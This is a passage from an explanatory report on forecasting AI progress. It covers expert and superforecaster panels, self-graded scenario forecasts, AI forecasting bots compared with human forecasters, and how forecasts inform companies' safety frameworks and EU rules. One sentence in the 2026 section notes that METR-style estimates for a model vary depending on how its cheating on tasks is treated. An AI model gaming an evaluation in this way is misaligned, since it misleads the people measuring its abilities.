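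With at most ten resolved questions, the ranking is also weak evidence of lasting skill. AI Digest found that people who expected more on one question tended to expect more on most others, so a correct guess about the general pace could improve several scores at once. If the same people do well again in the 2026 survey, that will be better evidence.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

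The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of the survey's problems by inviting particular experts and questioning them repeatedly. Murphy and colleagues recruited from lists of prominent people in four fields and let invitees recommend others. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies.

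Panelists receive five or six questions about once a month. For numerical questions they usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

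The experts who take part may differ from those who don't. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the four main recruitment lists completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as how much time someone has for surveys.

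#### Where the groups disagree

Experts usually expect faster progress than the public does. In the first wave, the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 50% for the public. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on most questions.

Experts and superforecasters also mostly agree, but they differ on self-driving taxis, which will soon provide a useful test. Experts expected these vehicles to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while superforecasters expected 2% and the public 5%. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drug discovery. They expected 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, compared with 25% for experts, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

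LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, over nine months, but the public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

Few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines. The table includes one that has and three open questions where later results already give a good indication of the forecast's accuracy.

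| Question | When asked | Experts' median | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's longest 80% task time horizon by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | About 4 hours |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | August–September 2025 | 10% chance | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

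The FrontierMath forecast was too low but not unreasonable, since the outcome fell just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts, and the public's median was lower, at 27%. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% about half a year earlier. Their starting figure of 24%, from OpenAI's own tests, may have helped them, since it was higher than the 19% from Epoch AI's tests that LEAP gave its panelists.

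LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was a much bigger surprise. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that the four best earlier models had each solved only one. Fifteen problems are too few to measure ability precisely. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was clearly too low for the published score, but the underlying improvement may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

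The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved when LEAP asked about them. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to settle LEAP's question, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, must credibly report that someone has found a solution. If people testify that AI gave substantial help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

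The outcome could therefore depend as much on the deadline as on whether AI can do the mathematics. Some panelists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. LEAP's question requires a report of a solution, not the award itself, so an early statement from the institute might be enough. Without one, the question about 2027 resolves "no", and panelists who doubted AI's mathematical ability would score well even if their doubts were mistaken. The experts gave a 20% chance for 2030, when this delay is much less likely to decide the answer.

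#### Why the early results look so one-sided

In all four rows, AI did better than the median expert expected, but the table makes the panel look less accurate than it may prove to be. When a question asks for the highest score by a deadline, a single result can show early that a forecast was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline passes. The fairest comparison includes every question with the same deadline, and only the FrontierMath row had reached its deadline.

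These questions also provide little evidence about whom to put on a panel. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers on FrontierMath, METR's time horizon and the Millennium Prize Problems, so both groups will receive similar scores.

Changes to a benchmark could make some of LEAP's forecasts look too high. Experts expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers by the end of 2030. Epoch AI has since corrected the benchmark, but LEAP's rules call for using the April 2025 version if possible. If no system can earn points on the roughly one third of problems that were faulty, even a perfect system might not reach 75%.

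Another LEAP question was when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched them, which makes an early date more likely.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

Few forecasters publish numerical predictions and later check them. Cotra did so for 2025 and concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. This surprised her because a common view is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

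Her account of the revenue error shows how misleading an explanation after the fact can be. She had misread the question as asking for the companies' total revenue in 2025, and this seemed to explain the error because that total turned out to be close to her forecast of $17 billion. She then realized that the misreading had not affected her forecast, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was annualized, by the growth she expected. Organizers could avoid this kind of confusion by asking forecasters to write down their calculation with their answer.

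*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each measure rose with the predicted rate, and estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That number depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they first averaged within categories to stop this subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

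The individual results varied widely:

- **Programming scores.** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI reached about $20 billion in annualized revenue, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value.** OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, about four months late.
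- **Task time horizons.** METR's 80% measure grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on its published graph, which contained an error.

The project also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. One exception was the leading AI company's lead over its rivals, which the project had expected to be three to nine months and now estimates at two months at most. The descriptive grades deserve less weight because the people who wrote the predictions also decided whether vague phrases had come true.

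A scenario is also harder to score than a forecast. It gives one path without a probability for each part, so a miss could mean that its creators were overconfident or that they had thought other paths quite possible. Still, its specific published figures let anyone see that progress on most of these measures was slower than the scenario described.

The survey respondents, Cotra and *AI 2027* all overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasts aren't independent, though, because Cotra and several AI Futures Project staff also took the survey.

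### What is known about 2026

AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on January 25, and most of its answers depend on values at the end of December. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest result so far. In September, 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version. If the judge accepts that version as comparable, all forecasts below 90% will be too low.

In January, Cotra published her own forecasts for several similar measures. At the time, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was at 154 and the three companies' combined annualized revenue was about $30.5 billion.

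| Measure at the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| METR's longest 50% task time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Highest ECI score | 169 | Not given |
| Combined annualized revenue | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1% to 7% |

Having learned from 2025, she based her median revenue forecast on growth of 3.6 times, rather than a little under four times from an outdated figure. The upper end of her revenue range is almost tenfold growth, and her range for public concern includes no rise. December's revenue figures and polls will show whether these ranges were wide enough.

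Her mathematics forecast already looks too low. An ECI score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, and she expected the real score to be nearer 80%. GPT-6 Astra has since done better than that on the hardest tier, although corrections to the problems make the comparison imperfect. Her forecast for METR's measure is harder to judge. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary so much depending on how its cheating is treated that, judged by this model alone, her forecast could be far too high or far too low.

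*AI 2027* made bolder forecasts for 2026. In a typical path from its model, the 80% task time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, whose result METR published in May, is now estimated at roughly four hours. To get from there to 120 hours, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks until December. In the scenario, the leading company also reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion.

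The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their forecasts later during 2025. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's results for new models. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above another forecaster's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded them again a few months later. One surprise is normal, but several in the same direction suggest that forecasters are revising their forecasts too little after each one.

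## Human forecasters beside AI forecasting systems

AI systems can now make forecasts for a few dollars each, and on some tests they are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The evidence that they are equally accurate is good for questions that resolve within a few months, but thin for questions about AI milestones. Even if their accuracy were exactly equal, that would be a reason to use people and AI together rather than to stop training people.

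### Metaculus's professionals against bots

A forecasting bot is usually a program that searches the news, prompts a language model for forecasts and combines them. Metaculus compares the best bots with its Pro Forecasters, who are among the most accurate people on the site. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions in a bot tournament, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect which bots it chose. It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts using a head-to-head score, which is below zero if the Pros were more accurate.

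| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies the interval in the last row. On a yes-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave 57% to an outcome that the Pros gave 70%, and −1.25 if they gave it 69%.

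Across the two 2026 seasons combined, the Pros are about 1 point ahead, with an interval from 4 points ahead to 2 points behind. A human lead as large as the one in 2025 is now very unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible.

The Pros' lead over the bots may have widened in 2025 partly because the questions changed. Metaculus used only yes-no questions in 2024, then added numerical and multiple-choice ones, on which the Pros tended to lead by more. By spring 2026 the bots were 3.5 points ahead on numerical questions (only 21) and 5.0 points behind on multiple-choice questions (only 9).

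Bots have also had trouble keeping their answers consistent. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* describes a 2024 check of question sets in which two probabilities should add up to a third. The bot team's sum was on average 1.24 times what it should have been, compared with 1.02 for the Pros.

Single bots trail people by more than teams of bots do. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament did worse, scoring −12.1, so an organizer who wants AI forecasts should combine a few good systems.

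### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events over about four months, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centers. Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

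A Cup has only about fifty questions, so winning one is weak evidence of who is best. The bots' repeated high placings are stronger evidence of their skill. A bot came third in the spring Cup, and two bots and two people from that Cup's top ten were in the top ten again midway through the summer Cup. However, the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Either good AI forecasting systems are now cheap to build, or luck plays a large part in how the top bots rank.

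Some developers of forecasting bots point to profits instead. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such profits partly reflect speed, since a bot can search hundreds of markets for a mispriced contract while a person studies one. Developers whose bots lost money also have less reason to talk about it.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

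ForecastBench takes half of its questions from data series, such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A one-sided test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and values of 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, and by July Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events.

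The superforecasters never answered the same questions as these systems. According to Dominus, 39 of them forecast once, on July 21, 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. To compare forecasts from different years, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. On the 0-to-1 scale, the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035) and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). The 0.005 difference between them is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

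This method assumes that market prices were about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If trading by bots has made prices more accurate since 2024, the comparison underrates the newer systems.

The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026. No results from that round seem to be public as of early December.

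#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc. has a commercial stake in the answer, but several of its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. This limits the comparison because matching the median of people who each answered once is easier than matching a good team.

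Metaculus's comparison partly addresses this, because it collects new human forecasts every season and combines ten people's answers, and the gap between people and AI systems nearly closed there too. Good Judgment cited Metaculus in July as evidence that people still led by a large margin, before *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September.

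Good Judgment also objects that some "market questions" are about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients, by contrast, ask about new situations with little data. This objection matters less for AI milestones, since many of them are also numbers in a public table, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue.

The most serious charge against AI forecasting systems is that they copy human forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had warned of this problem a year earlier, calling it circular to compare an AI system with a human crowd whose forecasts it can copy.

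Dominus's analysis suggests that copying the market price explains the scores of ordinary models but not those of the best ones. Seeing the price raised the typical Brier Index of ForecastBench's baseline models from 51.5% to 68.1%, still below the 70.9% they would have got by submitting the price unchanged. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above that 70.9%, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

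Good Judgment's favorite evidence that human forecasters have an advantage over AI is a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. This is thin evidence of a general human advantage, because when a cut happens, saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006, and the US central bank schedules just eight such decisions a year.

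### What the tests leave out

#### Longer horizons

Metaculus's seasons and its Cup last about four months, but a question about next year's AI revenue may take more than a year to resolve. The Hindustan Times cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished between events as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. No comparable result exists for AI forecasters because good ones are too new. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks that human judgment still has an edge on questions that take years to resolve.

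Researchers can test an AI system on past events without waiting, but only if the system has no information about the outcomes. For systems built in 2026, the first fair results for one-year forecasts will be available in 2027.

#### Conditional questions

Planners may want answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if a company releases a model early or a government restricts chip exports. Another post on Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before it was published, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

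Testing whether a forecaster understands causes is even harder, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. The institute is trying such tests with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one decision.

#### AI milestones

Metaculus includes questions about AI in its tournaments, such as one in spring 2026 on whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. But its analysis breaks the scores down by type of question, not by subject, so it doesn't show whether bots match the Pros on AI. Even a breakdown by subject would include too few AI questions to tell, because AI was one of 17 subject categories and accounted for only a handful of the 99 shared questions.

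The public examples of individual questions are mixed. In one, Metaculus asked how its own bots would rank in a Quarterly Cup. The bots were in 277th and 299th place at the time, and the Pros gave them a 0.7% chance of reaching the required rank. The bots forecast 81%, and they reached it. Their forecast was right for a poor reason, since they hadn't found their current rank and were simply optimistic about AI. On a yes-no question, the difference between those two forecasts is worth about 475 points. Averaged over 100 questions, it would raise the bots' score by almost 5 points, far more than the gap in either 2026 season.

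Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. For example, a forecast from summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One such miss would prove little, since something with a 5% chance happens one time in 20, but Alexander describes a run of underestimates. The experts he spoke to disagreed about the cause. Some think the underestimates are one large mistake, counted many times because AI abilities improve together. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works in most fields, works badly for AI.

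If reliance on base rates causes the human error, as some argue, bots may share it because people taught it to them. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus states that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most Metaculus questions but probably not for those about benchmark records. An organizer could test its effect cheaply by running the same bot on AI questions with and without that statement in the prompt.

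Telling a bot to be more optimistic doesn't solve the problem. According to the institute's experts, a system told to assume rapid AI progress raises its numbers on every AI question without working out what that progress would lead to.

### What happens when people forecast with AI

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which is now old. The researchers recruited people online in November 2023, randomly gave each person one of three assistants, and analyzed the answers of 991 who forecast six numbers for the end of that year. Two groups had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed either to reason like a superforecaster or to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that declined to forecast.

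Forecasters with the good GPT-4 Turbo assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and those with the bad one had errors 28% smaller. Without one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one.

One of the experiment's six questions asked people to predict how many AI papers researchers would post on a preprint site that December. When asked directly, the good assistant gave an answer that was 55% too low, and the bad one gave an answer more than four times too high. Yet people using the good assistant had errors 56% smaller than the control group's, and those using the bad one had errors 31% smaller. Talking to the model may have helped people even when its number was wrong, perhaps by giving them a sensible scale to think about. This is only one question, though, and *LLM-based Agents for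 Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment can't show why the assistants helped.

Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI assistance helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones. They measured skill with only three short questions, so they could easily have missed a difference. The study also had no group working without AI, and its participants were far less skilled than superforecasters.

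A small pilot with newer models had much less encouraging results on average. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 people in teams of three and gave each team ten Polymarket questions. Some teams could use one of four language models. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they used it. The scores are on the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

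| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people who had AI scored about 0.136 on average, barely better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned with the model did very well, and Ming found that they scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other perspectives. Intelligence tests predicted accuracy among people working alone but not among those with AI. If that holds up, an organizer whose panel will use AI should rely less on such tests to choose its members.

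These results should be replicated before anyone acts on them. The groups are tiny, and Ming assigned people to them afterwards, based on how they had worked. Some of the scores are also odd. People who really adopted a model's answers should have scored about as well as the model, but they did worse than even the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071. The nine "checkers" would have scored better by forecasting 50% on every question.

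#### Whether forecasts become more alike

If everyone on a panel asks the same model, their errors may become more similar, so averaging will remove less of the error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI advice as a new kind of social influence, a single source that many forecasters consult privately. Suppose 40 people have typical errors of 15 points with a correlation of 0.3. Their average is typically off by 8.5 points. If AI reduces each person's typical error to 12 points but raises the correlation to 0.7, the panel's average becomes less accurate, typically off by 10.1 points, even though every member has improved.

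The evidence on whether AI advice makes a crowd of forecasters less accurate is mixed. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't find consistent harm, but *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice helped individuals and hurt the crowd. Using several models may not fully solve the problem, because many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). The best combinations included models such as Grok 4, whose forecasts differed more from the rest.

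The simplest protection, as in team discussions, is for panelists to record a private forecast before they open the AI tool and a second one afterwards.

### Why a tie favors using both

Human forecasts remain useful alongside AI forecasts until the AI is clearly more accurate, unless people and AI make the same errors. If both have the same typical error in their probabilities, and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the two forecasts reduces the squared error by 20%. If the AI's typical error were only half as large as the people's, with the same correlation, the average would be worse than the AI forecast alone, and giving the human forecast a smaller weight wouldn't help either.

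*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarizes work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and language models were more accurate than groups of either alone. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a tournament about new ventures, averaging the best human's predictions with the best model's brought no gain. Adding weaker forecasters to stronger ones generally made the results worse.

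The better argument for AI systems is that they are cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander paid the company FutureSearch $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. At that price, he could have bought over 1,000 for the price of one human forecast. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a similar Metaculus tool, Autocast, that takes almost any question. An organizer with 500 questions about AI should give nearly all of them to AI systems and reserve human forecasters for the few where a better answer would matter most.

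### What people would still do

People still have to decide which questions are worth asking. Good Judgment collects topics from the people who will use the forecasts, which a bot working through a list can't do. People can also learn things that aren't online, for example by asking a benchmark's maintainers whether they plan to correct it before the deadline.

Checking an AI system's reasons is harder, and forecasting training is most clearly useful here. Alexander asked FutureSearch for the chance that colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. It gave 7% and cited 212 sources, but its explanation described this as a very high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", a condition that was not in the question. If 7% is the chance without that acceleration, someone who thinks the acceleration is 30% likely and would raise the chance to 30% should answer about 14%.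 A reviewer who has learned to split a forecast into cases would notice the added condition, which a reviewer impressed by the number of sources might miss.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, lists other faults to look for: pages the system couldn't open, mistakes in applying probability, overconfidence and missed connections. He is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people. He now asks how much human supervision these systems still need.

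A course for such reviewers would spend less time on gathering information, which AI does faster, and more on choosing comparison classes, writing questions and finding hidden assumptions. Like the original course, it could be short and cheap. But no published trial seems to have tested whether training makes people better at correcting AI forecasts, and the "checkers" in Ming's pilot suggest that human review can do harm.

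How long human forecasters will be worth including depends on whether AI forecasting has a ceiling near the human level. Alexander's post cites a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because much of what remains is unpredictable. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year or two. The small change between Metaculus's spring and summer results does not show whether there is such a ceiling.

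An organizer can start the panel before settling that debate, and store the AI system's forecast, the reviewer's private forecast and the final forecast for each question. If the final forecasts aren't more accurate than the AI system's over a few hundred questions, the organizer should stop letting reviewers change the forecasts and have them work on the questions instead.

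## How AI milestone forecasts are used in decisions

A forecast changes a decision only if someone would act differently on a different number. Suppose an AI company can spend $2 million on better security now. If it doesn't, and a model with dangerous hacking skills arrives within a year, it will lose $20 million. Assume for now that the security would prevent the whole loss. Spending costs $2 million whatever happens, while waiting costs $20 million times the probability p that the model arrives. The company should spend if

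p > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided = $2 million ÷ $20 million = 10%.

| Probability | Cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2 million | $5 million | Act |
| 10% | $2 million | $2 million | Either |
| 2% | $2 million | $0.4 million | Wait |

If the true probability is 25% and the forecaster says 2%, the company waits, which leaves it $3 million worse off on average. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 83% is also off by 23 percentage points, and it worsens the expected Brier score by the same 0.053 on the 0-to-1 scale. But this second error costs the company nothing, because it would act either way.

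Errors about low probabilities matter most when a precaution is cheap compared with the loss. If the security cost only $200,000, the threshold would be 1%, and a forecast of 0.5% when the true probability was 2% would lead to the wrong choice. That error worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0002, so an organizer would need roughly 2,700 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An ordinary track record therefore shows little about who forecasts small probabilities well.

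The choice of panel can change a decision. Someone who prepares for any milestone with at least a 5% chance would have prepared for AI's gold-level Olympiad result if they had relied on the 2022 tournament's domain experts (8.6%), but not if they had relied on its superforecasters (2.3%).

The rule gets harder to use as the possible loss grows. For a possible loss of $20 billion, the $2 million precaution has a threshold of 0.01%, lower than any panel can forecast reliably. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any spending on precautions, while the harms of too much caution, such as research nobody pursues, are hard to measure. They favor measures useful in many scenarios, such as building up government expertise in testing AI systems. For example, if the company's new security would also prevent $2 million of ordinary cybercrime, the purchase is justified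 without a forecast.

Forecasts are most useful for preparations that take longer than the warning a test would give. A company that could install the security in a week, for example, could wait until a test showed that it was necessary.

### RAND and the US government

The RAND Forecasting Initiative was meant to help with policy decisions. It continued two earlier university platforms, Foretell at Georgetown and INFER at the University of Maryland. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 questions over seven seasons.

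*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes how some forecasts were used. A RAND team studying whether China could make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. One team member expected the results to help shape proposals for US policy on AI. A US government client also collected forecasts on several security topics, including China's AI technology, to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events.

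The forecasts reached people who advise the government, but the overview doesn't name any policy, budget or plan that changed because of one. Joseph Matveyenko, one of the two trainees RAND interviewed, had borrowed the program's methods but had not yet used its forecasts directly in his own work.

Better evidence would take little effort to collect. Before seeing a forecast, the client could write down what it planned to do and what probability would change that plan. A later reader could see whether the forecast crossed that threshold and whether the plan changed.

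In 2026, Sarma and colleagues called for forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. The organizers would track the accuracy of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, to learn how much weight to give each on longer-range questions.

Sarma and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that such forecasts would have much influence by themselves. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. If reaching a milestone doesn't have that effect, a forecast that gives it a 60% chance of being reached next year probably won't either.

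They still recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make an agency reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. These events would start a review rather than an automatic response, because the right response is hard to know beforehand. An agency could do the same with forecasts, for example by holding a review whenever a panel's probability of such an event within a year rises above 20%.

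### AI developers' safety frameworks

Many AI developers have published frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists scheduled testing and commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready. These rules depend mainly on measurements rather than forecasts.

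Measurements have changed what at least one company did. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that reviews AI companies' safety practices, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for one of the framework's cyberattack danger levels, though it did not reach any of the levels themselves. Google responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner. The alert gave early warning without anyone having to estimate a probability.

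Some safeguards must be in place before a company trains a model, so the company can't wait for test results before adding them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires a hypothetical developer to strengthen its protection against theft before it develops a model that succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more. To follow this rule, the developer has to predict what its next models will be able to do.

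The trend a developer uses to forecast AI progress can change what it should do. Suppose a developer needs a new protection in place before its models can handle eight-hour projects, and the protection takes a year to build. Its best model can now handle two-hour projects, so the task time horizon must double twice to reach eight hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the developer has 14 months and can finish in time. If it doubles every four months, the developer has only eight months and should delay the model or find a faster way to protect it.

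Companies use expected dates in their planning. In a 2026 update on its safety goals, Anthropic said it had reordered its security work. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". The expected date seems to have affected which security measures the company considered practical. But that date is a loose range without a probability, and Anthropic doesn't say what it would have done if it had expected powerful AI in five years.

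Forecasts are also less likely to change a decision if a company's framework doesn't specify what level of danger requires action or who decides. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. It advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

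### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for forecasts from developers. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an edition of a newsletter on EU regulation, reports 29 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

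Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. For each risk with such tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a time range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

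The code also allows, but does not require, developers to "take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

Other parts of the code give these estimates a possible role in decisions:

- Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, considering how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.
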